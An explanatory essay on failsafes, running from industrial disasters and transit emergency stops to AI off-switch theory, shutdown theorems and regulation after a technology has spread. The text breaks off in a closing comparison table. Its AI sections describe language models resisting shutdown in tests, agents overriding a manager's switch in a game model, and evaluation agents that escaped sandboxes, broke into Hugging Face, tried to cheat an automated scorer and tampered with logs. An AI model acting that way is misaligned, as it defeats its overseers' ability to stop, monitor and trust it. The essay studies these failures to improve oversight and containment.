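On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. The reaction heated the tank until gas escaped through the relief valve and drifted over the city, killing thousands of people.

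The plant had several systems that should have prevented or limited the release:

- A refrigeration unit was meant to keep the liquid cold enough for any reaction to be slow. Managers had shut it down months earlier.
- A temperature alarm was meant to warn of a reaction. Without refrigeration the tank was always warmer than the alarm's setting, so the alarm was useless.
- A scrubber was meant to neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda. It was on standby.
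- A flare tower was meant to burn the gas. Workers had disconnected it to replace a corroded pipe.
- Water jets were meant to knock the gas down. They could not reach the height at which it was escaping.

Union Carbide, the American parent company, blamed the water on sabotage, while others blamed routine pipe washing. The condition of the protective equipment is much less disputed. Even in working order, the scrubber and flare might not have been enough, because their designers had planned for much smaller releases. Refrigeration would at least have slowed the reaction and given people more time.

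These layers of protection were not independent, because the same managers ran them all on the same shrinking budget. A decision to save money can be a common-cause failure, and separate power supplies or different mechanisms do not protect against it.

### The stop button at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The moving steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez describes surveillance video that shows riders passing McCluskey for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before someone called emergency services, roughly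 18 minutes after the fall.

Indifference is only part of the explanation. Two riders pulled at him briefly before moving on, so at least some were willing to help but did not think of the button. Perez also cites a study of security footage showing that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

Trained professionals also leave failsafes unused. If an aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high as it nears the runway, its landing approach is unstable and the crew must "go around", which means climbing away and trying again. Crews do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites. As a failsafe, the rule has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 97%.

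An autopilot could go around whenever an approach exceeded a set limit, so a pilot's reluctance to delay the passengers would no longer affect the decision. But someone still has to choose that limit, and an airline that finds go-arounds too frequent may ask for a looser one. Uber's one-second delay was a similar choice, made long before the emergency.

### Why people give up their protection

False alarms make people impatient with a failsafe. One Therac-25 operator testified that she had become insensitive to the machine's frequent malfunction messages, most of which did not involve patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. An operator who has pressed "proceed" thousands of times without harm has good reason to expect no harm the next time.

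Years without an accident mislead owners in a similar way. Suppose a plant needs a failsafe once in 20 years on average and the owner switches it off. The chance of five years without an accident is then e^(−5/20), or 78%, compared with over 99% with a working failsafe. The owner will probably see no accidents in either case, and will have lower costs with the failsafe off, so can easily conclude that the plant never needed it.

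The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in 1997 how such choices accumulate. Managers try to cut costs and workers try to save effort, and both push an organisation towards the limit of safe operation. Nobody can see exactly where that limit is. Several layers of protection make it even harder to see, because losing one has no visible effect while the others still work. Each department can make a reasonable saving without knowing that another has done the same.

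The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a related pattern in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets at all. When engineers found damage after early flights, they analysed it and judged it acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, they widened the range they considered normal. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". She argued that the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules, so enforcing those rules more strictly would not have stopped them.

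Both theories are easier to apply after an accident than before one. Organisations constantly make small departures from their original plans, and most are harmless or even improvements. To tell which are dangerous, someone has to compare the machine's present condition with the original safety case, not just with its condition last month.

### Recording every bypass

Technicians sometimes have good reason to bypass a failsafe, for instance to repair a sensor without stopping the plant. If the failsafe is out of service for a fraction f of the time, and demands are equally likely at any moment, then:

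overall PFD = f + (1 − f) × PFD in service

The device tested once a year in the earlier example had a PFD of 0.9%. Bypassing it has these effects:

| Time out of service each year | Overall PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 114 |
| 1 day | 1.1% | 87 |
| 1 week | 2.8% | 36 |
| 30 days | 9.0% | 11 |

A single day is enough to move this device from safety integrity level 2 to level 1. The true effect may be larger, because people often bypass failsafes during start-up or repairs, when demands are more likely than usual. Without a log, nobody knows f, and the device may often be switched off without the calculated PFD reflecting it.

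A log should record who approved the bypass, what replaces the missing protection and when the bypass ends. It helps only if someone reads it and can refuse an extension. For a machine with no staff nearby, it is safer to make the bypass expire automatically, or to prevent the machine from starting while a failsafe is off. Uber had already programmed its software not to engage outside its mapped routes, so it could also have programmed it not to engage without full emergency braking. But Uber would have had to impose that restriction on itself, which is a reason to have an outsider check it.

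### Authority and practice

People are more likely to use an emergency stop if they know about it and don't expect punishment. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and injure riders. According to Perez, it ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. London's railway byelaws instead make it an offence to activate an emergency system without reasonable cause. That deters pranks but leaves people free to act on an honest mistake, if they know the rule.

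A worker who notices a danger may not have the authority to stop the machine. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. This rule gives most workers less authority than sailors had on aircraft carriers, where even the most junior sailor on the flight deck could halt operations.

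After McCluskey's death, Boston's transit authority, the MBTA, ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. On 31 July 2026 the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead of her pressed the button. This happened within about two minutes, by Perez's account, and she escaped with a hand injury.

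This is encouraging but doesn't prove the campaign worked. The rider may have remembered the earlier death from the news, or might have pressed the button anyway. A passenger pressed the stop button when an escalator at Boston's Back Bay station ran backwards in 2021, years before the campaign, according to CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned*. A better test would compare how quickly riders pressed the button in many accidents before and after the campaign.

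Giving one person clear responsibility may also help. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) describes a fall after which the station manager shut down the escalators in about 57 seconds. A driverless machine in a public place may have no such person nearby, so it needs a stop that any passer-by can recognise and use without an account or password.

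Scheduled drills would show whether people can find the stop and whether it still works. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills" for AI agents, which are AI models connected to software tools. The organisation would order its agents to stop, then check that they had lost access to its systems and had stopped acting. It would have to test the agents together, because tests of single agents miss some of what they can do as a group. The proposal comes without results showing that such drills prevent accidents. A successful drill is also good evidence only if the agents would respond the same way to a real order.

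## Failsafes under attack, and AI agents that can act on their own off switch

A PFD applies when the demands on a failsafe arise regardless of its condition. For example, a latch may be stuck when a reactor has to shut down, but the stuck latch did not cause the emergency. An attacker, however, can disable the failsafe first and then create the danger it was built to stop. The failsafe will then almost certainly fail, however reliable its parts are.

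### Triton

In 2017, attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety controllers, the computers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. They installed malware known as Triton, which could rewrite the controllers' programs. According to a US indictment unsealed in 2022, they designed it to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal.

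During the attack, the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down twice, in June and in August, and investigators found the malware only after the second shutdown. The security company FireEye reported that redundant processors in a controller had failed a check on whether their programs matched. The check was designed for ordinary faults, and it exposed the attack only because the attackers made a mistake. The controllers also had a physical key that blocks reprogramming in one position, but someone had left it in another.

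Suppose a plant needs its failsafe once in 10 years and the failsafe has a PFD of 1 in 1,000. Random failures then cause an accident once in 10,000 years. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an attacker disables the failsafe and creates the danger, accidents happen about once in 900 years. Making the hardware ten times more reliable would increase this only to about 990 years. Tables of failure rates don't include the chance of such an attack, which depends on who wants to harm the plant and can change overnight.

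An attacker can also search for the rare situations in which a failsafe doesn't work. If it fails in 1 situation out of 10,000, someone who can try 30,000 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one in which it fails. A maker needs the same number of trials to support a PFD of 1 in 10,000. But the attacker can recreate the situation they found, so the failsafe may be almost certain to fail on the next demand.

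Redundancy also helps less against an attacker who can defeat protective channels one at a time. Suppose each attempt on a channel succeeds 1 time in 100. Defeating two independent channels in the same attempt would take about 10,000 attempts on average. If the first channel stays defeated while the attacker works on the second, defeating both takes about 200. The second channel keeps its full value only if a breach of the first triggers a shutdown or a quick repair.

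Spurious trips can also be deliberate. Someone who only wants to stop a plant can trigger its failsafe, and this is easier if the plant is designed to shut down whenever it loses a signal.

### The off-switch game

An AI agent may itself work against the failsafe that is supposed to stop it. It doesn't need to be malicious to do this. An agent that has been switched off can't finish its task, so avoiding the switch can help it achieve almost any goal.

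In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley described the "off-switch game", in which an agent would do better to leave its off switch alone. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) explains the game and then extends it. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to allow the action. Both receive the same payoff, but the agent is unsure what it will be.

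Suppose the agent calculates a 95% chance that its task is worth +10 and a 5% chance that it is harmful and worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth:

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5

A perfect judge would allow the good task and stop the harmful one, so waiting is worth:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5

The agent therefore gains 1 by waiting. Now suppose the judge makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, whichever kind of task it is:

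0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4

Waiting is now worse than acting, because the judge blocks too many good tasks. The judge can be wrong up to about 9.5% of the time before waiting stops paying. That limit depends on how likely the agent thinks harm is:

| Agent's estimate that the task is harmful | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
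|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain its task is good expects to gain nothing by waiting, even if the agent is wrong. Overconfidence therefore removes its reason to defer when a person most needs to step in.

Agrawal and colleagues derive a similar limit for a more realistic judge, who makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely. Let the agent's estimate of the payoff follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how erratic the judge is. The agent does at least as well by waiting only if:

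|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

When σ and β are both 1, the mean must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Doubling σ, the agent's uncertainty, makes this range four times as wide, and doubling β halves it.

The argument depends on the agent valuing what the person values. It also needs someone to judge the agent's actions, and in a fully autonomous system no person is available in time. A runtime monitor could judge them instead, but if it is wrong 20% of the time, the agent in the example would still calculate that it does better by bypassing the monitor.

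### Three theorems about a shutdown button

Many agents have a definite goal and no uncertainty about its value. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether such an agent could shut down when someone presses a button, avoid interfering with the button, and otherwise pursue its goal competently. He proves three theorems that make this look difficult. When he writes that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something, he means only that it acts as if it did.

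His first theorem shows that an agent that prefers either running or being shut down will try to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will press the button, and the agent could cut this to 2% by interfering. If the agent prefers to keep running, interfering raises its chance of the better outcome from 90% to 98%, so it interferes. If it prefers to be shut down, it tries to get the button pressed. The theorem assumes that interference has no drawbacks for the agent and that the agent doesn't object to it in itself.

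The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely lack a preference either way, even if its designer wants it to. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of equal length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, then it must prefer a long run with 5 to that short run. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

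The third theorem concerns cost. Suppose the agent is patient enough to give up one fact today for two more tomorrow. It has these options:

| Option | Facts today | Facts tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 12 |
| C | 10 | None, because someone has pressed the button |

Because the agent is patient, it prefers B to A. If it also prefers A to C, it must prefer B to C, so it will give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. By similar reasoning, an agent that prefers C to A will sometimes give something up to be shut down. A more patient agent will give up more to avoid or cause shutdown, but patience is part of what makes it useful.

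A designer can be sure that an agent won't interfere with the button only if the agent violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. On a first look, Thornley found no condition for which it was clear both that developers could train a useful agent to violate it and that violating it would keep the agent from interfering. He is exploring completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or treat them as equally good. An agent that violates it might have no preference between a short run and a long one, even if one of them yielded an extra fact.

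The theorems do not show that any existing model meets their conditions, and they apply only to agents that can affect their own off switch. Thornley contrasts such agents with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that does not know about its off switch and cannot reach it. In artificial tests, some language models have resisted shutdown to finish a task, even after being told to allow it, but these tests do not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

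### Agents that accept shutdown only when alone

Testing each agent separately may not be enough. Agrawal and colleagues give an example of two agents that would each wait for a person's approval if the other were switched off, but neither waits when both are running.

The agents control separate advertising campaigns for one firm, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to make a small profit and the other to make a small loss. If both campaigns run, they share a budget. An agent can launch its campaign without giving the manager a chance to stop it, wait for the manager, or scrap the campaign. The first agent expects these payoffs:

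| First agent's choice | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

Waiting is best only in the last column. In the other two, waiting would let the manager run the second campaign alone, which the first agent expects to lose money. Once the first agent launches, the second agent does better by launching too, with an expected payoff of 0.10 instead of 0.03. Both therefore override the manager, although each would expect about 0.4 if both waited.

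When acting alone, each agent prefers waiting by only 0.01, so a slight change is enough to reverse its choice. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same effect with many other ways of combining the payoffs, but they leave most of those results for a longer version. If the payoffs of the two actions are simply added, agents that accept shutdown separately also accept it together. The model leaves out communication between agents, which could help them agree to wait or to avoid the manager. It also lets each agent override the manager's switch. If they couldn't, their incentives would matter much less.

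### An AI whose first goal is to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores the opposite approach, building on earlier work by others. The developer makes shutdown the AI's main goal and the useful task its secondary goal. The AI runs inside a deliberately weak inner sandbox (a closed computing environment), with a shutdown button just outside it. A much stronger sandbox surrounds both. An AI too weak to reach the button works on its task, while one strong enough to be dangerous escapes the inner sandbox and switches itself off.

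For example, the developer could set up a website that shuts the AI down if the AI visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted internet access would then visit that site first.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI this way, provided that four assumptions hold:

- For every dangerous ability, a lower level of ability is enough to reach the button.
- Developers test an AI at that lower level before they build a more powerful one.
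- The AI presses the button at once, without doing anything else first.
- People then stop building stronger AI.

He calls these assumptions "rather strong" and does not claim that they hold. The first requires developers to anticipate every dangerous ability. The last looks weakest, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to make the button harder to reach. Each time it does, the AI can become more capable before the failsafe acts.

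Some machines are dangerous when they stop. Conitzer describes an AI whose goal is to shut itself down. It works for years before it finds a way, and by then people depend on it. If it were running a chemical plant, the shutdown could cause an accident.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face involved both containment measures and alarms. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that isolated virtual computers, called sandboxes, were supposed to keep the agents away from outside systems. Many agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with one another. They could obtain software through an internal service, and they used it to get out. OpenAI had also turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models'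 full abilities.

OpenAI's technical report gives most of this chronology:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an evaluation, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the software service, and take it offline |
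| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |

Perez recounts that Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. That protected Hugging Face but did not stop OpenAI's agents, which went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI identified its agents as the source nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking on its data.

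Switching everything off took longer still. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the model family that drove the attack had been shut down. They then found another copy in use and shut it down on 29 July.

The 27 June alert worked as detection, but the next step toward a safe state failed because people decided to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July response did not know how significant the agents' communication was, even though another team had noticed it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

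The outside review covers only part of this history. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

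Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary that the agents developed a way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. If an agent can alter the records a monitor relies on, the monitor is not independent of that agent.

The tasks helped create the danger. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. Reporting failure is a useful safe state for an agent, and usually little is lost when it does so. Removing impossible tasks, or giving credit for an honest report of failure, would reduce how often the containment is needed.

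OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. That is encouraging, but OpenAI measured this itself, on a test it already understood. Fewer attempts also do not make the containment any stronger against the agents that still try.

The incident also bears on Conitzer's last assumption. Two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service, OpenAI restarted the evaluations after making repairs it thought were sufficient, but the agents got out again the next day.

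### Stopping the program that carries out the actions

A language model produces text. The text may contain a request to send an email or delete a file, but nothing happens until another program carries out the request. An AI agent combines the two in a loop:

1. The model produces a request.
2. The surrounding program reads it and checks whether the agent has permission.
3. If so, the program carries it out, using the agent's accounts and network connection.
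4. The program sends the result back to the model, which produces the next request.

A person can tell the model to stop, but the instruction is only more text for the model to process. Whether the model stops depends on its training and the other text it has been given. A stop at step 2 or 3 does not depend on how the model responds. If the program blocks every request from the model, the model can keep producing text but can't affect anything outside it. A runtime monitor blocks a complex controller's commands in the same way.

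The theorems matter much less here, because an agent that cannot affect the stop gains nothing by preferring to keep running. But this holds only if the agent has no access to the stop. In July, some agents gained control of the machines that hosted their sandboxes. An agent that escapes in this way could also disable a stop that runs on the same machine or uses an account the agent can change. The controls need to be somewhere else, such as in the network equipment, in a separate cloud account or at the power supply.

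Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should not rely only on safeguards built into the model or the agent software. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends strong sandboxes and limiting access to what the task requires. It also advises running the model and carrying out the agent's actions on separate computers where possible. DIGIT adds that the network should block connections by default and allow only necessary ones, and that agents may still escape a sandbox.

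The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. An opinion article in Gulf News says this may mean ending the agent's processes, cutting its network access and cutting its link to its model. Each step covers a gap left by the others. Without its model, the agent can't choose new actions, but a program it has already started may keep running. Cutting network access keeps that program from reaching other systems. Neither cut stops work the agent has already handed to an outside service, or an agent that can reach another copy of the model.

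Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has just sent a payment instruction. Stopping the agent does not cancel the payment, so someone has to check whether it has gone through. As in a chemical plant, the order of shutdown matters. The owner would normally block new actions first, then either reverse half-finished transactions or let them complete, and finally withdraw the agent's access. If the agent is attacking other systems, it may be better to cut everything at once and repair the records later.

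Such a stop has to be tested against agents that try to get around it. Thirty thousand successful stops of agents that never try are weak evidence that it would stop one that does. OpenAI recommends continually using AI agents to attack an organisation's own controls, since an ordinary software change can open a new gap. The owner can close any gap these agents find, but even if they find none, a more capable agent might still succeed.

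Somebody or something also has to trigger the stop. According to Gulf News, OpenAI now pauses any activity that sets off its most severe alerts unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If nobody answers, the work stops. On 27 June the default was to continue, and the evaluation kept running because nobody decided to end it. Half an hour is still a long time for software that can take many actions a minute. For an agent with no one on call, a safer rule is to pause at once and wait for a person to approve the restart, provided the task can tolerate pauses caused by false alarms.

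## Regulating a technology after it has spread

An inadequate failsafe may still be replaceable if someone can find the machines that contain it and get their owners to act. People have long disagreed about whether governments can do this once a technology is in wide use. The best-known pessimistic argument comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy.

### Collingridge's dilemma

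In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that a technology is hard to control both early and late in its life. Early on, a government can change the technology easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, businesses and customers depend on the technology, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

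Collingridge thought control was still possible, and Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma but neglect his remedies. He wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are discovered quickly and that have a low "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. Control costs tend to be high if a technology has large units, takes years to build, requires a lot of capital or needs its own infrastructure. He also recommended keeping several technical options open. But he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence over it.

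In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) argues that experience has refuted the extreme version of the dilemma. A new technology often harms people in familiar ways, so regulators need not wait to learn what the harm might be. They already know, for example, that a driverless lorry can crush someone. Parson also counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes, even though engineers can't fully calculate their risks. A small number of competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety control in principle. He expects more trouble with general capabilities that have many uses, and with loosely defined fields such as artificial intelligence, where a rule can easily cover the wrong things.

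### The pacing problem and its critics

A related claim is that technology changes faster than law, which Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) call the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Their book's introduction gives the example of privacy rules that describe a technology as it was when officials drafted them but miss later changes. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) adds that legislatures, regulators and courts may even be slowing down, which leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others with no real oversight.

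The Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, treats Collingridge's dilemma as largely a restatement of the pacing problem. But the two problems can occur separately. A government might pass a law within weeks of a disaster and then need a decade to get the required equipment into the machines.

Several legal scholars think the slogan exaggerates. Bennett Moses, in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, observes that most new technology creates no need for law to catch up. For example, killing someone is murder whatever device the killer uses. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, objects to the idea that law trails technology, because law also shapes what people build and how they understand it. She describes a mouse genetically engineered to develop cancer. The United States allowed a patent on it and Canada refused, although their patent laws were worded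 almost identically.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that early, specialised rules do harm. Lawmakers have to guess where a technology is heading, large companies influence the result, and agencies then find the rules too cumbersome to update. He would rely mostly on general law, such as the duty to compensate people for injuries.

That duty gives a manufacturer a reason to make safer machines. But awarding damages for one crash does not repair the other 9,999 machines with the same fault. Somebody also needs the power to order repairs or stop the machines from being used. That power can also be general, and the cases below include old laws that worked well on new technology.

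### The grounding of the 737 MAX

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. After the first of the two MCAS crashes, in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later examined the FAA's risk analysis under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

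China banned the aircraft the day after the second crash and other countries followed, while American officials at first saw "no basis" for a grounding, according to Rappler. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, three days after the crash. No repair was ready, but the order removed the danger to passengers at once because it stopped the aircraft from flying.

The repair took much longer. Levin (2020) called the 20-month grounding the longest of any jetliner in American history, and noted that Boeing's shares had lost half their value since the second crash. The pandemic had also hurt the company by then. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, but airlines had to complete specified work on the aircraft and any required training before they flew it again, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). Reuters' *U.S. lifts Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* describes software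 upgrades and new pilot training, which the FAA had reviewed with authorities from Canada, Brazil and the European Union. American Airlines resumed MAX flights on 29 December, according to Law360's *Aviation Watch*.

The FAA did this under its existing authority over unsafe aircraft, so Congress did not have to pass a law about MCAS. This supports the critics of the pacing problem. The delay in acting between the two crashes came from a judgement about risk.

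### Recalls of driverless and driver-assistance cars

American law has allowed the government to require recalls of unsafe cars since 1966, long before cars contained software. Manufacturers can now often repair a recalled car by sending it a software update over a mobile or home internet connection, so the owner doesn't have to take it to a garage.

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo had updated its whole fleet by 12 January 2024, about a month after the crashes, and in February it formally recalled the software in 444 cars.

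Regulating Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a driver supervises, took far longer. A driver using it died in Florida in May 2016. In 2017 American accident investigators recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers are paying attention. In 2021 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a formal investigation of crashes with stationary emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023, more than seven years after the death, and began sending out an update with more warnings and checks on drivers.

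Waymo and Tesla could both update their cars wirelessly, and their recalls differed mainly in how long it took to agree that there was a defect. Waymo could hardly blame a driver for its collisions, while Tesla maintained that drivers were responsible for supervising Autopilot. A wireless update shortens only the last stage of a recall, after somebody has decided what to change.

The update may also fail to solve the problem. NHTSA opened a new investigation in April 2024 after crashes involving updated Teslas. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further cases after the company installed its fix, and federal accident investigators opened their own inquiry in January 2026.

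### Half a century to fit train control

Positive train control is a failsafe that stops a train if its driver is about to pass a red signal or is going too fast for a curve. America's National Transportation Safety Board began calling for automatic train control after a head-on collision at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. The railways resisted because of the cost.

In September 2008 a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal while exchanging text messages, and 25 people died. Congress responded very quickly, passing a law the next month that required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

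Installation was slow. Railways had to equip thousands of locomotives, put up radio antennas along the tracks, and make the systems work together when one company's train ran on another's line. By autumn 2015 most railways were far from ready, and they warned that they would have to stop carrying passengers and some chemicals if Congress enforced the deadline. Congress extended it to 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress. By the end of 2020, the system was working on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of track where it was required.

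This is entrenchment as Collingridge described it. The country could not do without the railways, so the threat to stop unprotected trains was not credible. People died during the wait, including eight in Philadelphia in May 2015, when a train entered a curve with a 50 mph limit at 106 mph on a stretch where the system was not yet operating.

### Drones that identify themselves and drones that only warn

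Reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for much of three days in December 2018 and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 passengers. Police never identified an operator. The United States addresses this kind of problem with remote identification, which requires a drone to broadcast its identity and position, and that of its controller or take-off point. The FAA published its rule in January 2021 and began full enforcement against pilots in March 2024. Owners of older drones can comply by attaching a small broadcasting module.

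Remote identification helps the authorities find the person flying a drone, if that person has complied, but it does not stop the drone from entering dangerous airspace. Someone planning an attack can build a drone without a transmitter, so the rule works best on careless owners.

The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, had voluntarily gone further. For more than a decade its software had blocked flights near places such as major airports unless the pilot got an unlock. In January 2025 DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. It said that responsibility belonged with operators, and that remote identification now let the authorities enforce their own rules. The FAA had never required the blocks, so DJI was free to remove them. A software update extended the change to drones already in use, so a company can weaken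 a failsafe across a whole fleet as easily as it can improve one.

### CFCs and strong encryption

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Parson counts this among the cases where scientists discovered a new way for an established product to do harm. He finds such cases slow and contentious, because honest scientific doubt gets mixed up with the interests of the companies involved.

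The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to wider cuts. Chemical companies opposed the cuts less because they were developing substitutes. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out, which required rich countries to end almost all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Stopping the supply of new gas was enough to reduce emissions as old equipment wore out, so nobody had to trace each refrigerator.

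The correction was incomplete and slow to take effect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again. The gases stay in the air for decades, so scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until around 2066.

Strong encryption turned out differently. In the early 1990s, American officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it to hide their messages. The government's export rules treated encryption software as a munition, and in 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while officials held copies of the keys. But the programmer Phil Zimmermann had already released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and it had spread abroad. Supporters later printed its source code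 as a book, which people could legally export and scan.

Few buyers wanted the Clipper chip. A 1999 survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so the export controls mainly handicapped American companies. The government relaxed most of them in January 2000. But some software still supported the deliberately weak encryption that companies had built for export in the 1990s, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some websites and browsers into using it.

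Many security specialists think the government was wrong to see strong encryption as harmful, and online banking and shopping now depend on it. Whether or not the government's aim was right, the case is still good evidence about how well a technology can be controlled after it has spread.

### The cases compared

The figures in the last column depend on when one considers the harm to have become known. For train control, the figure is 51 years counting from Darien and 12 years counting from the 2008 law.

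| Case | Producers | Can units be traced? | Does an update reach them? | Is copying free? | Is there a substitute? | Years from known harm to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | One | Yes | Yes, through mechanics | No | Other airliners | 2 |
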